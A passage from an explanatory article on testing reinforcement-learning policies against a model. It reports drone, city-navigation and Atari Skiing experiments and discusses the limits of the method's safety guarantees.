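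In the second experiment, a drone had to fly to a goal in gusty wind without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area. Its model has 25,517 states, and the required probability of safety was 0.95. Other researchers had computed five policies for different levels of wind noise, with safety as a design goal. At the three lower levels, the algorithm proved that the policy was safe from every state where safety was possible. At noise level 0.75 it found 15 states where the policy was unsafe but a safer one existed, and at level 1.0 it found 775, or 3% of all states.

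Random testing, by contrast, found an average of 613 failed tests at level 0.75, with a budget of 50,000 queries and at most three steps per test. If the starting states were spread evenly, only about ten of its tests would have begun in one of the 15 avoidable states, so the 613 failures would have given a developer little to repair. Nearly all the other failures must have come from states where no policy could meet the requirement, or from bad luck in states where the policy met it, since a safe state may still fail up to 5% of the time.

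Ranking saved a smaller share of the running time when the wind was noisier. At the lowest noise level, the algorithm took 4.5 minutes with ranking and 30 minutes without it, a saving of 85%. At the highest, it took 40 minutes with ranking and 67 without, a saving of 40%.

The same approach works for performance if expected reward replaces the probability of safety. On a map of part of Barcelona with 426 states, an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The algorithm queried the agent at crossings, where its choices mostly matter. It found several crossings where one policy took a wrong turn, and proved that another policy behaved optimally from every state. With a budget of 2,000 queries, random testing of the faulty policy found only about 13 failing states on average.

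The largest experiment used the Atari game Skiing. A state consists of the skier's position, the tilt of the skis and the speed, which gives about 2.2 million states. To run fewer tests, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar important states and tested 20% of each group. For each test, they let the agent ski from the chosen state. If it hit a tree or a pole in any of a group's tests, they counted the whole group as failing, and otherwise as safe.

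Grouping the states, with an average of 25 per group, cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. The total time fell less, from 127 minutes to 86. The results suggested that the agent avoids collisions unless it starts too close to an obstacle.

Grouping states gives up the guarantee, because the tester checks only some of the states in each group. If one state in a group of 25 is dangerous, testing five of them misses it 80% of the time, and the tester then counts all 25 as safe. Even if five of the 25 are dangerous, the tester misses all five in 29% of cases. If the tester does find the one dangerous state, the other 24 are wrongly counted as failing. In the experiments, larger groups exaggerated the unsafe regions more, so the algorithm needed more tests around them.

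### What the guarantee depends on

Without grouping, a safe verdict from this method is stronger evidence than passing an ordinary test suite, because it covers every run from the state being checked, including rare runs that no tester has seen. The method needs only the policy's actions in selected states, so the size of the network matters little, unlike in a proof about the whole network. The verdict still depends on the model and on the policy always taking the same action in the same state.

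The model must have a finite number of states, but the drone moves through continuous space, so that space first had to be divided into regions. The verdict holds in the continuous space only if the policy behaves consistently within each region.

The model's probabilities must also be right. Suppose the model gives a drone a 0.05% chance of meeting a fatal gust at each step, whatever the drone does. Over 100 steps, its probability of staying safe is 0.951, just above a threshold of 0.95. If the real chance is 0.1%, the true probability is 0.905, and the drone crashes almost twice as often as the model predicts. More queries wouldn't reveal the error, because they only give information about the policy. To find it, the tester would have to compare the model with recorded flights.

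A model learned from traces, such as the models CASTLE builds, has errors of this kind because it is based on a limited number of observations. A tester could still use it to choose which decisions to check first, then test those decisions in the real simulator. But the bounds would hold only for the learned model unless the tester allowed for its uncertainty, for instance by calculating the pessimistic estimate over all transition probabilities that fit the data. Pranger and colleagues list learned models as future work, along with policies that act at random.

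A single query per state isn't enough for a stochastic policy. The robot that moves up from edge tiles with probability 0.51 and right with probability 0.49 answers "up" on all three tiles in 13% of cases. The algorithm would then treat those three answers as fixed and classify the robot as safe from everywhere, although it can slide into the lava on its first move. This is simple to fix in principle if the tester can read the action probabilities from the network. The algorithm would replace the actions with a single average, weighted by those probabilities, instead of deleting all but one. If the tester can only watch which action the robot picks, the tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated queries, and the guarantee becomes statistical again.
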